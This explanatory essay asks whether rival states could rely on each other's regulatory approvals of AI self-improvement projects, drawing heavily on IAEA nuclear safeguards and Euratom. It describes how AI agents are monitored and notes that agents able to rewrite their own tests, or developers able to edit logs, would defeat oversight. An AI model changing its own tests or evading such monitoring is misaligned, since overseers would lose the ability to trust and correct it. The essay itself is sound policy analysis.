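# Whether international review of AI self-improvement can rely on national regulators' findings

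## What is being approved, who approves it and what reliance means

AI self-improvement means AI systems doing work that makes themselves or their successors more capable. It is recursive when each gain helps produce the next. The leading AI companies already use their models for much of this work, and some researchers and campaigners want governments to oversee or limit it. A regulator in the developer's own country would decide first on any particular project, and other countries would then have to decide how far to rely on its findings. Governments routinely make such decisions about nuclear material, medicines and aircraft, through institutions that took decades to build. No international approval system exists for AI self-improvement.

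In a hypothetical case, a developer in State A wants AI agents (systems that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as running code) to do most of the research on its next model. The agents would propose experiments, write the code, launch the training runs and interpret the results. People would set the goals and decide whether to release the finished model. State A's regulator studies the plan, tests the safeguards and approves the project. State B, a rival with its own AI developers, receives a copy of the approval and has to decide whether to accept it.

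If State B accepts an approval based on poor testing, it may hold its own developers back while a dangerous project goes ahead in State A. If it rejects a sound approval, it gives its developers a reason to start their own project, perhaps with less care. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) treats the decision to begin as a game in which each party chooses while another faces the same choice. State B is in roughly that position, because it considers its own next move when it interprets State A's approval, and State A knows that it does.

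### What counts as AI self-improvement

The two states could easily mean different things by "recursive self-improvement", because developers do not agree on the term. According to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press report, some companies apply it to any feedback from AI on how to improve a model, while others reserve it for AI that works toward that goal fully autonomously. Programmers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next, which meets the looser definition, but nobody has yet met the stricter one.

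Sorting projects by who checks the improvements is more useful. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, call a system "human-in-the-loop" when a person reviews each change. In a "human-on-the-loop" system, an automatic check, such as a test suite or a proof checker, passes or fails each change, while people audit the outcomes and control what goes into use. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes, and no person reviews them. Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026), in *How to govern self-improving AI*, reserve the term recursive self-improvement for this last arrangement, in which people take no part in any step from the first idea for a change to its adoption.

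State A's project is human-on-the-loop, as is nearly all the research in the survey by Chen and colleagues, though they warn that outsiders can see industrial practice only through what companies choose to publish. The project may not stay that way. In its essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, expects human review to become the bottleneck once people can no longer read code as fast as Claude writes it. A developer in a race has an obvious motive to cut back that review, and a project can slide from supervised to nearly closed without anyone changing the written plan.

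Chen and colleagues also distinguish bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed, external test, from open-ended self-improvement, which also changes the test or the process of improvement itself. If State A's agents can only try to raise their score on a test that people wrote, the regulator has something stable to measure, but if they can rewrite the test, State B can learn very little from a rising score. An approval is therefore of little use to State B unless it specifies which kind of improvement it covers.

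### How far it has gone

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, as of August. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, gives the March figure as 1%. Claude "leads" work when it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, and none of the work measured was fully autonomous.

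The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), described how Anthropic calculated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator graded the result from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). The scale comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI and has its own list of over sixty research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5. Such a percentage depends on how the list divides up the work, so two regulators could both report that AI leads a quarter of a project and mean different things. State B would therefore need the list as well as the percentage.

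It would also need to know what supervision consists of. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, KSL reported. An automatic check screened every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in a month. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. Around 50 of those go to a human reviewer, according to IT之家. Engineers also direct and review the agents' work, so human oversight is not limited to those 50 transcripts. Still, "the agents operate under human supervision" could describe both this arrangement and one in which people look at almost everything.

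Scribner (2026) reports in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that an OpenAI employee said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments at human direction. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* adds that OpenAI's systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days.

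An Anthropic experiment, published in April 2026, comes close to a small version of State A's project. The company gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic still considers choosing goals a large weakness in Claude, and State A's developer plans to leave that task to people.

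None of this settles whether AI research will become fully automated. *When AI Builds AI*, an expert workshop report (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), notes that only some observers take AI's growing part in research as evidence that full automation is on the way. State B does not have to settle the question, because the project before it is of a kind that is already possible, in which AI does most of the research and people still decide what goes ahead.

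### Who could approve it

State A's regulator is a stronger body than most countries have. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) names the UK AI Security Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology among the government organisations that evaluate models for abilities related to autonomous AI research. Most such bodies, known as AI safety institutes, examine a model only with its developer's consent. Their evaluations are not licences, and they cannot forbid a project. Some regulators do have legal powers that the institutes lack.

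Pressure for firmer oversight grew during the autumn of 2026. In September, three civil society groups used the UN General Assembly to urge governments to limit recursive self-improvement (AI Safety Connect, *Statement on RSI 2026*, 2026). In December, the British politician Andy Burnham warned that it could take humans out of the loop and said an international agreement was urgently needed (Woollacott, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project to write practical guidance, starts from the premise that people broadly agree on the need for a new kind of oversight but have no consensus on its form.

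Ginns and colleagues offer one of the more detailed designs. Before a project began, human researchers would sort the agents' expected actions into tiers of risk. Routine work would run at full speed. Anything harder to reverse, such as a change to the next model's training process or to the tests used to evaluate it, would need a written case and a person's signature. A monitoring model from a different AI company would also have to approve all non-routine work, and would report to an outside review panel. The panel would report to a new government body and could bypass the company's board. A person would always have to approve the promotion of a successor model.

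All of this is still only proposed. The same article dismisses a moratorium as a near-term answer because it would require a system of verification and agreement among all leading developers in every major jurisdiction, and no such agreement is in sight. The problem is not limited to moratoriums. If State B holds back because State A's regulator has vouched for something, State B needs a way to check whether that assurance is sound.

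### Findings and approvals

State A's regulator sends both national findings and a national approval. The findings are factual conclusions about how much computing the project uses, which actions the agents can take without permission, and how often the safeguards worked in tests. The approval is the decision that, given those facts, the project may go ahead.

Suppose the regulator planted 200 forbidden actions in the agents' work and the monitor stopped 196 of them. State B might repeat the test, get the same result and still refuse, because its government thinks four misses in 200 is far too many for a system that takes a billion decisions a month. State A might answer that the four were minor and that a person would have caught them later. The two governments agree on what happened in the test but disagree about how much risk to accept, and more testing of the same sort will not resolve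 this.

Reviewers have already disagreed in a related way. METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI, examined Anthropic's August 2026 account of the dangers of automated research, with access to a private version and a good deal of unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Because a statement that the threshold has not been crossed depends partly on judgement, State B would do better to ask for the underlying measurements than for the statement itself.

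States should be able to rely on some of each other's measurements. Anthropic calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as quoted in Wheatley (2026), *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. But even a correct measurement can leave out what a reviewer needs to know. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomes the idea but points out that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which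 models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. State A could honestly report its new model's loss, and State B would still not know how good the model had become at research. Deciding whether a company had reached the monitoring milestone would again require judgement.

The two states have very little shared basis for approval. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are no agreed signals for when self-improving behaviour should trigger closer monitoring, and Conitzer argues that we lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. State A's regulator can mostly say only that it looked carefully and was satisfied, whereas an aircraft regulator can say that an aircraft meets a written standard.

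By approving a project, State A also promises to keep monitoring it and to stop it if something goes wrong. The findings describe tests already done, but the project will run for months, so the approval's value depends on State A's willingness to keep that promise. State B could verify every finding and still doubt that State A would stop a project that had just put State A ahead.

### Four degrees of reliance

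Reliance means using another authority's finding in place of some or all of one's own checking. It comes in degrees, and State B has four main choices.

| Degree of reliance | What State B takes from State A | What State B does for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance as it stands | The findings and the approval | Confirms that the approval is genuine and covers this project |
| Acceptance on audit | The findings and the approval | Examines how State A's regulator works, or relies on someone who has |
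| Checked findings | The findings that survive checking | Gathers its own evidence on selected points, then makes its own decision about the risk |
| Full repeat | Nothing beyond the developer's documents | Carries out the whole review and decides |

Accepting a national regulator's finding as it stands is quick and takes little work. States that want to do this routinely sign mutual recognition agreements, under which each party accepts specified tests, inspections or approvals made by the other. This suits partners who trust each other and products whose faults are found before they do much harm. Rivals would need a great deal of trust in each other to rely on it for a project whose failure might be hard to reverse.

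Under acceptance on audit, State B examines the regulator rather than the project. It would check whether the staff understand the technology, can access the developer's systems, and have ever refused an approval. The weakness is that an audit shows how a regulator handles ordinary cases. A government that rarely interferes with its regulator may still pressure it over an exceptional case, and the country's most powerful AI project is likely to be one.

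State B verifies checked findings by gathering its own evidence to test what State A has told it. State B might confirm the computing figures and one or two safeguard tests, take the rest on trust, and then reach its own view of the risk. This fits the distinction between findings and approvals best, because State B never has to adopt State A's tolerance for risk. The difficulty is access, even for an invited reviewer. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and a rival government can expect to see less than METR did.

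A full repeat involves no reliance, so it requires the least trust from State B and may look like the safe choice to a suspicious state. It also requires the most trust from State A, because State B's experts would need the same access as State A's regulator, including to the training methods that the developer guards most closely. That access would show State A's rival how to build the model, so State A would very likely refuse.

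Findings go out of date under all four degrees of reliance. The share of research at Anthropic that Claude led rose from 1% to 26% in five months. If a regulator had approved a project there in March on the finding that AI led almost none of the work, that finding would have been accurate in March but out of date by August. A full repeat of the review would have the same problem if it took six months. Whichever degree of reliance State B chooses, it needs to set an expiry date or list the changes that would send the project back for review.

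Even a careful review of the file cannot reveal a project that was never declared. State B could repeat every test on the approved project and learn nothing about a second one that State A's developer never reported. Finding undeclared activity requires evidence from outside the declaration, and a regulator that does not know about the activity cannot supply it.

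## How the IAEA checks a state's own nuclear accounts

Nuclear safeguards are the most developed example of an international body checking national findings. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, try to establish whether a state has taken uranium or plutonium out of its civilian nuclear industry to make weapons. The national regulator alone decides whether a reactor can be built and licensed, and only the findings about nuclear material go to the IAEA for checking.

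The rules come from *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), a model agreement known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Every state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must conclude a comprehensive agreement with the IAEA, according to *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (IAEA, 2016). The agreement covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities.

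### From the plant to a conclusion

At a plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium, for example, the operator defines "material balance areas", zones where staff can measure everything that enters and leaves. Staff record each delivery and shipment, and periodically count and measure everything on site. The operator then compares that count with the total calculated from the records.

The figures then go to the state system of accounting and control, the national authority and procedures that track nuclear material and report on it. According to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, the national authority checks the operator's performance, tests whether measurement error can explain any missing material, arranges access for inspectors, and writes the reports. Under the IAEA's model agreement, the state must report a change in stock within 30 days of the end of the month, and the full balance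 within 30 days of a physical count. If it has reason to think it has lost more than an agreed amount, it must report this without delay.

IAEA inspectors then visit the plant. They compare its records with the state's reports, count containers, and weigh or analyse some of the contents. They can bring their own instruments, keep duplicates of samples they watch the staff take, and seal containers so that they can tell at the next visit whether anyone has opened them. The IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice before visiting a plutonium plant, although it can make some routine visits at random and without warning.

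The state keeps some control over inspections. It can object to a particular inspector and send its own officials to accompany the inspectors, who may not operate any equipment themselves. If a state keeps rejecting inspectors, the matter can go to the Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the IAEA. Rival states checking each other's AI projects would need similar rules, since neither would be likely to let the other send any engineer it wanted.

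Some of the evidence comes from other countries. When one state ships nuclear material to another, the IAEA compares the exporter's report with the importer's. A state that wants to hide a delivery therefore needs the supplier to leave it unreported too.

The IAEA usually sends the state its preliminary results within 60 days of an inspection. A later statement gives the amount of material unaccounted for in each balance area. Once a year, the IAEA also draws a conclusion about the state as a whole, using the inspections and any other information it has. The process starts with the state's declaration, but the IAEA is responsible for the conclusion. In a report to the Board on how it applies safeguards, the IAEA (2013) described these conclusions as independent, objective and based on "the Secretariat's own findings", meaning those of IAEA staff.

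### How the IAEA uses the state's work

Paragraph 7 of INFCIRC/153 requires the state to run an accounting system and the IAEA to verify that system's findings. The IAEA's verification must include "independent measurements and observations". Under paragraph 31, however, the IAEA must make full use of the state's system and avoid unnecessarily duplicating its work.

The two requirements are compatible because the state measures everything and the IAEA needs to remeasure only a sample. If the IAEA's results agree with the state's, it has grounds for using the state's figures for the rest, because the comparison could have shown that the state's figures were wrong.

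How much the IAEA inspects depends partly on how good the state's system is, but INFCIRC/153 sets a ceiling. For a plant that handles plutonium, routine inspection is limited to 30√E person-days a year, where E is the stock or the annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. A plant with a throughput of 400 kg could receive up to 600 person-days. A plant four times the size could receive only twice as much, so the maximum inspection per kilogram falls as plants get bigger. The ceiling for a reactor is 50 person-days a year.

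Below those ceilings, paragraph 81 lists what the IAEA must consider when it decides how often and how closely to inspect. This includes how effective the state's accounting system is, how promptly the state's reports arrive, how well they agree with the IAEA's own results, and how far plant operators are "functionally independent" of the accounting system. The IAEA now includes similar considerations among the state-specific factors it uses to plan its work. It also has separate arrangements with regional inspectorates such as Euratom.

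Paragraph 81 addresses independence between the operator and the accounting system, but does not mention independence from the government. The IAEA's *Systems of Accounting for and Control of Nuclear Material*, an article from about 1974, records an expert group's view that a state system is directed against diversion by "operators, individuals or groups within its jurisdiction". The IAEA, however, has to detect diversion by the state itself. A national authority could be excellent at catching dishonest operators and still falsify its accounts on government orders.

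State A's AI regulator would have the same limitation. Its job is to restrain the developer, and a long record of doing so would be real evidence that it can. But State B also has to consider that State A and the developer may want the same thing.

The 1974 article also shows how the IAEA tried to reward good national systems. At what it called level I, a state checks that operators can account for their material. At level II, the state continuously verifies that they have done so, which is close to the IAEA's own job. The Board had agreed that the IAEA could aim to detect only larger losses in level II states, and the IAEA would also verify the physical stock less often than the state did. If a state's system later fell short, the IAEA could return to full inspection.

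This was a sensible bargain, but according to the article, nobody had quantified how stricter national checks would improve the IAEA's own statements, and the two sides settled the difference mainly by negotiation. The article is clear that the duty to detect diversion belongs to the IAEA alone and "cannot be transferred".

INFCIRC/153 also protects industrial secrets. A state can keep sensitive design documents on its own premises for inspectors to read there. It can also ask for a special material balance area around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors measure what goes in and what comes out without seeing how the step works. An AI developer would find this attractive, but the method works for plutonium because the amounts going in and coming out have to match. Nobody can check a training run this way, because computing power goes in and a model with uncertain abilities comes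 out.

### The material balance

The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) compares nuclear accounting to ordinary financial accounting but warns that the differences are vast. One difference is that a bank can count its money exactly, whereas plutonium powder sticks to the inside of pipes and every measurement of it has some error.

The basic sum is simple:

Unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

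Suppose the fuel plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 390 kg. According to its books, 130 kg should remain. The staff measure 127 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for.

If the plant handled only finished fuel assemblies, the balance should be zero, and any other result would mean a mistake or a theft. With powders and liquids, some discrepancy is normal. The IAEA's standard figure for the uncertainty in closing a balance at a plutonium fuel plant is 0.5%, expressed as one standard deviation. For a throughput of 400 kg, that is 2 kg. If nobody has taken any material, the discrepancy should fall within two standard deviations, or 4 kg either way, about 95% of the time. The missing 3 kg is within that range, so it could be measurement error, but it could also be stolen plutonium.

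Losses are harder to detect at larger plants because measurement error grows with the amount of material handled. For plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, the standard figure for this error is 1%, expressed as one standard deviation. At a plant handling 800 kg of plutonium a year, that is 8 kg, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. A loss would have to reach 24 kg to stand out at three standard deviations. The operator can close the balance more often or divide the plant into smaller areas, so that each balance covers less material, but both cost money and interrupt work. This is one reason the IAEA uses seals and cameras as well as accounting.

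A state that understands the measurement error can try to remove so little material at a time that each loss falls within it. It can also write false figures for the closing stock so that the accounts balance. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal this, so the inspectors have to measure the material.

### How much matters, and how soon

INFCIRC/153 sets the aim of "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and the IAEA has put numbers on both terms. A significant quantity is the approximate amount at which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg, which is more than the roughly 6 kg in the Nagasaki bomb because it allows for losses in manufacture.

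The IAEA's traditional timeliness goals are the periods within which it aims to detect the sudden removal of a significant quantity. It bases them on the "conversion time", an estimate of how long a prepared state would need to turn the material into metal weapon parts. The table lists the conversion times and the goals.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Traditional goal |
|---|---|---|---|
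| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For the most dangerous materials, the IAEA's target time for detecting a diversion is longer than the conversion time, so a state could in principle finish the metal parts before the IAEA noticed. It would still have to assemble the weapon. The system therefore depends partly on deterrence, which requires governments to expect that inspectors would soon find out and other governments would react.

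AI self-improvement has no agreed equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity or conversion time, and even Anthropic and METR disagreed about Anthropic's own warning threshold. Without an agreed significant quantity, an inspector cannot calculate how much to check.

### How many items to check

A standard formula gives the size of the sample. Let N be the number of items in a store, d the number that the state has falsified, and b the chance of missing the diversion that the inspectors are willing to accept. The number to check is:

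n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

If inspectors choose n items at random, they miss each falsified item with a probability of about 1 − n/N, and they miss all d of them with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this second probability equal to b and solving for n gives the formula.

Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each containing 1 kg of plutonium according to the state's records. The state has taken 8 kg by emptying eight cans and refilling them with something else, so d is 8. The inspectors accept a 10% chance of missing this, so b is 0.1. The eighth root of 0.1 is just under 0.75, and the formula gives 50.02. The inspectors round up and check 51 cans, about a quarter of the total.

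The IAEA commonly uses three levels of detection probability, which it calls low, medium and high. For the same store they give these samples:

| Desired chance of catching the diversion | Cans to check out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 20% (low) | 6 |
| 50% (medium) | 17 |
| 90% (high) | 51 |

These numbers hold only if the instruments identify every false can that inspectors check. If they identify only four out of five, checking 51 cans gives about an 84% chance of detection. Inspectors must also choose the cans at random, because a state that knew which ones they would check could avoid tampering with those.

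Instead of emptying whole cans, a state could take half the plutonium from each of 16 cans. The inspectors would then need to check only 27 cans, but with an instrument precise enough to detect that half the contents were missing. Or the state could take 40 grams from every can. The inspectors could then detect the removal by checking any one can, provided that they could measure a shortfall of 4%. To cover these possibilities, the IAEA divides its sample among two or three methods, taking quick, crude measurements of many items and slow, precise ones of a few.

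The sample can be small because a bomb needs several kilograms, which forces the state to tamper with several cans. If one can were enough, d would be 1 and the inspectors would have to check 180 of the 200 for the same 90% assurance. AI safeguard tests may well resemble the one-can case. If State A's regulator reported 200 tests and falsified only the one that revealed a serious failure, State B would have to repeat 180 of them to have a 90% chance of finding the falsified one. Sampling would still be useful against a regulator that was careless throughout, because its results would contain many errors.

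### North Korea in 1992

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. In its initial report that May, it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. INFCIRC/153 allows the IAEA to carry out inspections to verify a state's initial report. Inspectors took their own samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, including nuclear waste and wipes from surfaces in the reprocessing plant.

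The amount of americium in plutonium shows roughly when the plutonium was last purified. Reprocessing removes americium, which then builds up again as one form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays with a half-life of about 14 years. The IAEA's samples pointed to separate reprocessing operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium that North Korea presented also did not match the waste that had supposedly come from the same fuel.

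The IAEA now knew that the declaration was wrong, but not whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. To find out, it wanted to examine two sites that it believed held more waste. American satellite pictures suggested that North Korea had tried to disguise them. North Korea called them military sites and refused access. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection, which INFCIRC/153 allows when a state's information is inadequate. North Korea refused again and in March announced that it would leave the treaty.

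In April the Board of Governors referred the case to the UN Security Council. It did not have to prove that North Korea had diverted anything. Under paragraph 19, the Board only has to find that the IAEA "is not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place. That is a good rule for any agreement between parties that distrust each other, because a state that blocks an inspection cannot benefit from the lack of evidence. However, the referral did not get inspectors the access they lacked, and North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

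The North Korean case is the best argument for the independent measurements in paragraph 7. An inspector who had read only North Korea's declaration would have had no reason to suspect three operations instead of one. The samples were so informative because of a property of plutonium that no government can alter, but an AI project's logs have no equivalent. A developer can edit or delete them, and unless someone has protected against that beforehand, a later inspector may have nothing to compare them with.

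### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

The accounts that the IAEA checked in Iraq were broadly in order. During the 1980s, its inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and confirmed that the reactor fuel Iraq had declared was there. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme that used material and facilities Iraq had never declared. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the safeguards inspectors had no routine reason to enter.

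Routine inspections under INFCIRC/153 cover only a plant's records and the agreed "strategic points" within it. The sampling formula also leaves out undeclared items, because N is the number of items the state has declared.

After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared fuel and build a single weapon, hoping to make enough progress before the next inspection. The Gulf War interrupted the programme. Material accounting might have detected the diversion, but perhaps too late to stop Iraq from building the weapon.

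The gap was more in practice than in law. The agreement had always covered all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state had declared it, but many people in the field had come to believe that the IAEA could verify only what a state declared. After Iraq, the Board reconsidered and concluded that the IAEA had the right and the duty to verify that a declaration was complete as well as correct.

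The right to look for undeclared activity is of little use to the IAEA unless it has some idea where to look. In 1993 it began Programme 93+2, a review of how to strengthen its safeguards. The IAEA could carry out some of the resulting measures under its existing authority. Those that required states to grant it new powers went into the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

A state that adopts the protocol has to describe much more than its nuclear material. According to the IAEA's glossary, the state's declarations cover research related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the buildings on nuclear sites, the manufacture of relevant equipment, uranium mines, and certain exports. Inspectors also gain access to more places. The IAEA compares what it learns with satellite images, trade records, scientific papers, and information from other governments. If a state declares no enrichment work but its companies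 buy enrichment equipment, inspectors have reason to ask about the purchases.

For a state with both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. It first did so in 1999. This conclusion is stronger than a statement about declared material, but it rests on a different kind of evidence. Inspectors can calculate their chance of missing a diversion from a store of 200 cans, but they can't do the same for undeclared activity because nobody knows how many hidden sites there were to find. They can say only that they have looked widely and found no sign of such activity. The IAEA acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible. The protocol is voluntary, so a state can meet its basic NPT obligation without it.

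An AI agreement that covered only approved projects would repeat the mistake made before the discovery in Iraq. State B would also need declarations about the surrounding industry, perhaps including accounts of computing power, and information from sources other than State A. It would need both from the start, because the IAEA had been inspecting for decades before the discovery in Iraq persuaded governments to allow more.

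### Where the nuclear powers stand

States that have given up nuclear weapons must accept comprehensive safeguards. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such obligation. Each instead has a "voluntary offer agreement", under which it gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty, accept safeguards only on specified items.

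This difference affects what the IAEA can conclude. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that, for 2024, the IAEA found that nuclear material in selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states had stayed in peaceful use "or had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". These states can take material out of the system, and the IAEA's job is to check that they followed the agreed procedure. Its conclusion is not meant to cover their weapons programmes.

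In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear facilities to inspection, largely to show countries such as West Germany and Japan that safeguards would not put their industries at a disadvantage. Under the offer, the United States would share some of the burden of inspection but keep its military programme closed to inspectors.

The United States and China lead in AI, and both are exempt from full IAEA safeguards. The IAEA's record is therefore good evidence that an international body can check a national authority's findings, but weak evidence that either country would let one check its most important projects. The states that accepted full safeguards had also agreed not to build nuclear weapons. An agreement on AI self-improvement would have to start with states that are already doing the work and want to continue.

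Under a voluntary offer for AI, State A could invite inspectors into one data centre, where they could confirm that the approved project was running as described. When the work became strategically important, State A could move it elsewhere and correctly notify the inspectors. State B would then know very little about what State A was doing, even though every finding was true.

Even comprehensive safeguards have a military exception. Under paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, a state without nuclear weapons can remove material from safeguards for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel. It has to tell the IAEA the amount of material and promise not to make explosives with it, but the arrangement must not give the IAEA classified knowledge of the activity. This exception concerns only a few naval programmes, but an equivalent for AI could be much larger, because a model that does research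 for a company can do the same work for a defence ministry. If State A could exempt a project from inspection by calling it military, it would be most tempted to exempt the projects that most worried State B.

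## When the IAEA relies on regional inspectorates and capable states

The IAEA has to assume that a national authority would be complicit if its state diverted nuclear material, as Cooley and Moran conclude in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*. A regional inspectorate is harder to subvert because several states run it, so a government that wanted false accounts would need the other states' inspectors to cooperate. The two such bodies are Euratom, in the European Union, and ABACC, in Argentina and Brazil. Both check the same material in the same plants as the IAEA, so they help show how much of its own checking an international inspector will give up.

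### Euratom's inspectors and the IAEA's

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, began in 1958 with its own safeguards, and the United States agreed to let it inspect itself. Sterling Cole, the first head of the IAEA, fought this decision because he thought that it undermined the IAEA's main purpose and that other regions would soon demand the same privilege, perhaps through a "Latinatom".

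The Non-Proliferation Treaty made the disagreement a practical problem, because Euratom's members without nuclear weapons now had to accept IAEA safeguards on material that Euratom already inspected. According to a later IAEA account, Belgium, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the treaty in 1969 but said they would ratify it only once they had a satisfactory agreement on inspections. The CIA (1972) reported that Euratom wanted the IAEA only to verify its work, not to inspect civilian plants. West German industrialists felt especially strongly about this because they feared that rigorous IAEA inspections would put them at a disadvantage against competitors in countries outside the treaty, such as France.

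After seven rounds of negotiation, the two sides signed a compromise in April 1973. Under *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (IAEA, 1973), known as INFCIRC/193, Euratom collects reports from plant operators, keeps central accounts for all the states and sends the figures to the IAEA. As in any other state, the IAEA has to verify the findings with its own measurements. But the IAEA's inspectors were supposed to watch Euratom's inspectors wherever doing so would meet the purpose of a routine inspection.

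This led to two working arrangements. In the "observation regime", IAEA inspectors observed Euratom inspectors, and in "joint teams" they worked alongside them. Both turned out to be wasteful. *Safeguards in the European Union*, a 1995 article by the IAEA officials Thorstensen and Chitumbo, reports that the IAEA spent 450 person-days a year at one uranium fuel plant, mostly on observation. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples from Euratom plants for analysis, and Euratom probably took at least as many, although half the total would have been enough. The two organisations were also developing separate video surveillance systems.

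*How Euratom evaluates five years new partnership approach IAEA* (1997) reports that a joint review in 1991 found the IAEA was using far more inspectors in Euratom countries than its practice elsewhere would justify. An agreement meant to prevent duplication had produced more of it than the IAEA had with ordinary states. This happened because watching somebody weigh a container takes about as long as weighing it, so observation saves the observer almost no time.

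### The New Partnership Approach

On 28 April 1992 Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, and Euratom's commissioner, Cardoso e Cunha, signed the New Partnership Approach, which replaced both arrangements. Under its main rule, "one job, one person", one inspector would do each task and both organisations would use the result. The organisations also agreed to share laboratories, plan inspections together, choose common instruments and replace inspectors with equipment where possible.

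Thorstensen and Chitumbo describe how this would work at an ordinary power reactor. Inspectors would check the full stock once a year and make three shorter visits at quarterly intervals. One inspector from either organisation could make a shorter visit. Euratom could install and remove the sealed surveillance units without the IAEA, because a device on each unit would show where this had happened. Staff from both organisations would then review the results together in Luxembourg.

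The IAEA's inspection effort fell quickly.

| Where | Person-days a year before | Person-days a year after |
|---|---|---|
| A uranium fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 |
| A plant making mixed plutonium and uranium fuel | about 650 | 330 |
| A second mixed-fuel plant | about 410 | 290 in 1993, with 150 expected later |
| All the Euratom states under the agreement | about 3,000 | about 1,200 |

The partnership accounts for only part of the overall 60% fall. Two large plants had shut down, and the first mixed-fuel plant was not fully operating. Some of the remaining savings came from cutting visits that the IAEA's own criteria had never required. Still, results at the German uranium plant suggest that the partnership had a large effect, and the IAEA was able to move inspectors to the former Soviet states, where it had much new work.

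Blix told the IAEA's Board that he would not accept arrangements "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks". The IAEA would need access to all necessary information and would have to draw its own conclusions. In practice, though, the IAEA relies on Euratom's work when a Euratom inspector makes the only visit to a reactor that quarter. Suppose the two organisations split the 51 cans to be checked in the earlier example of a 200-can store. Checking 26 cans itself would give the IAEA only about a 67% chance of detecting the diversion. To claim the full 90%, it has to trust Euratom's readings of the other 25. Under the partnership, quality control on each other's work was supposed to justify that trust.

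### Rivals, but not enemies

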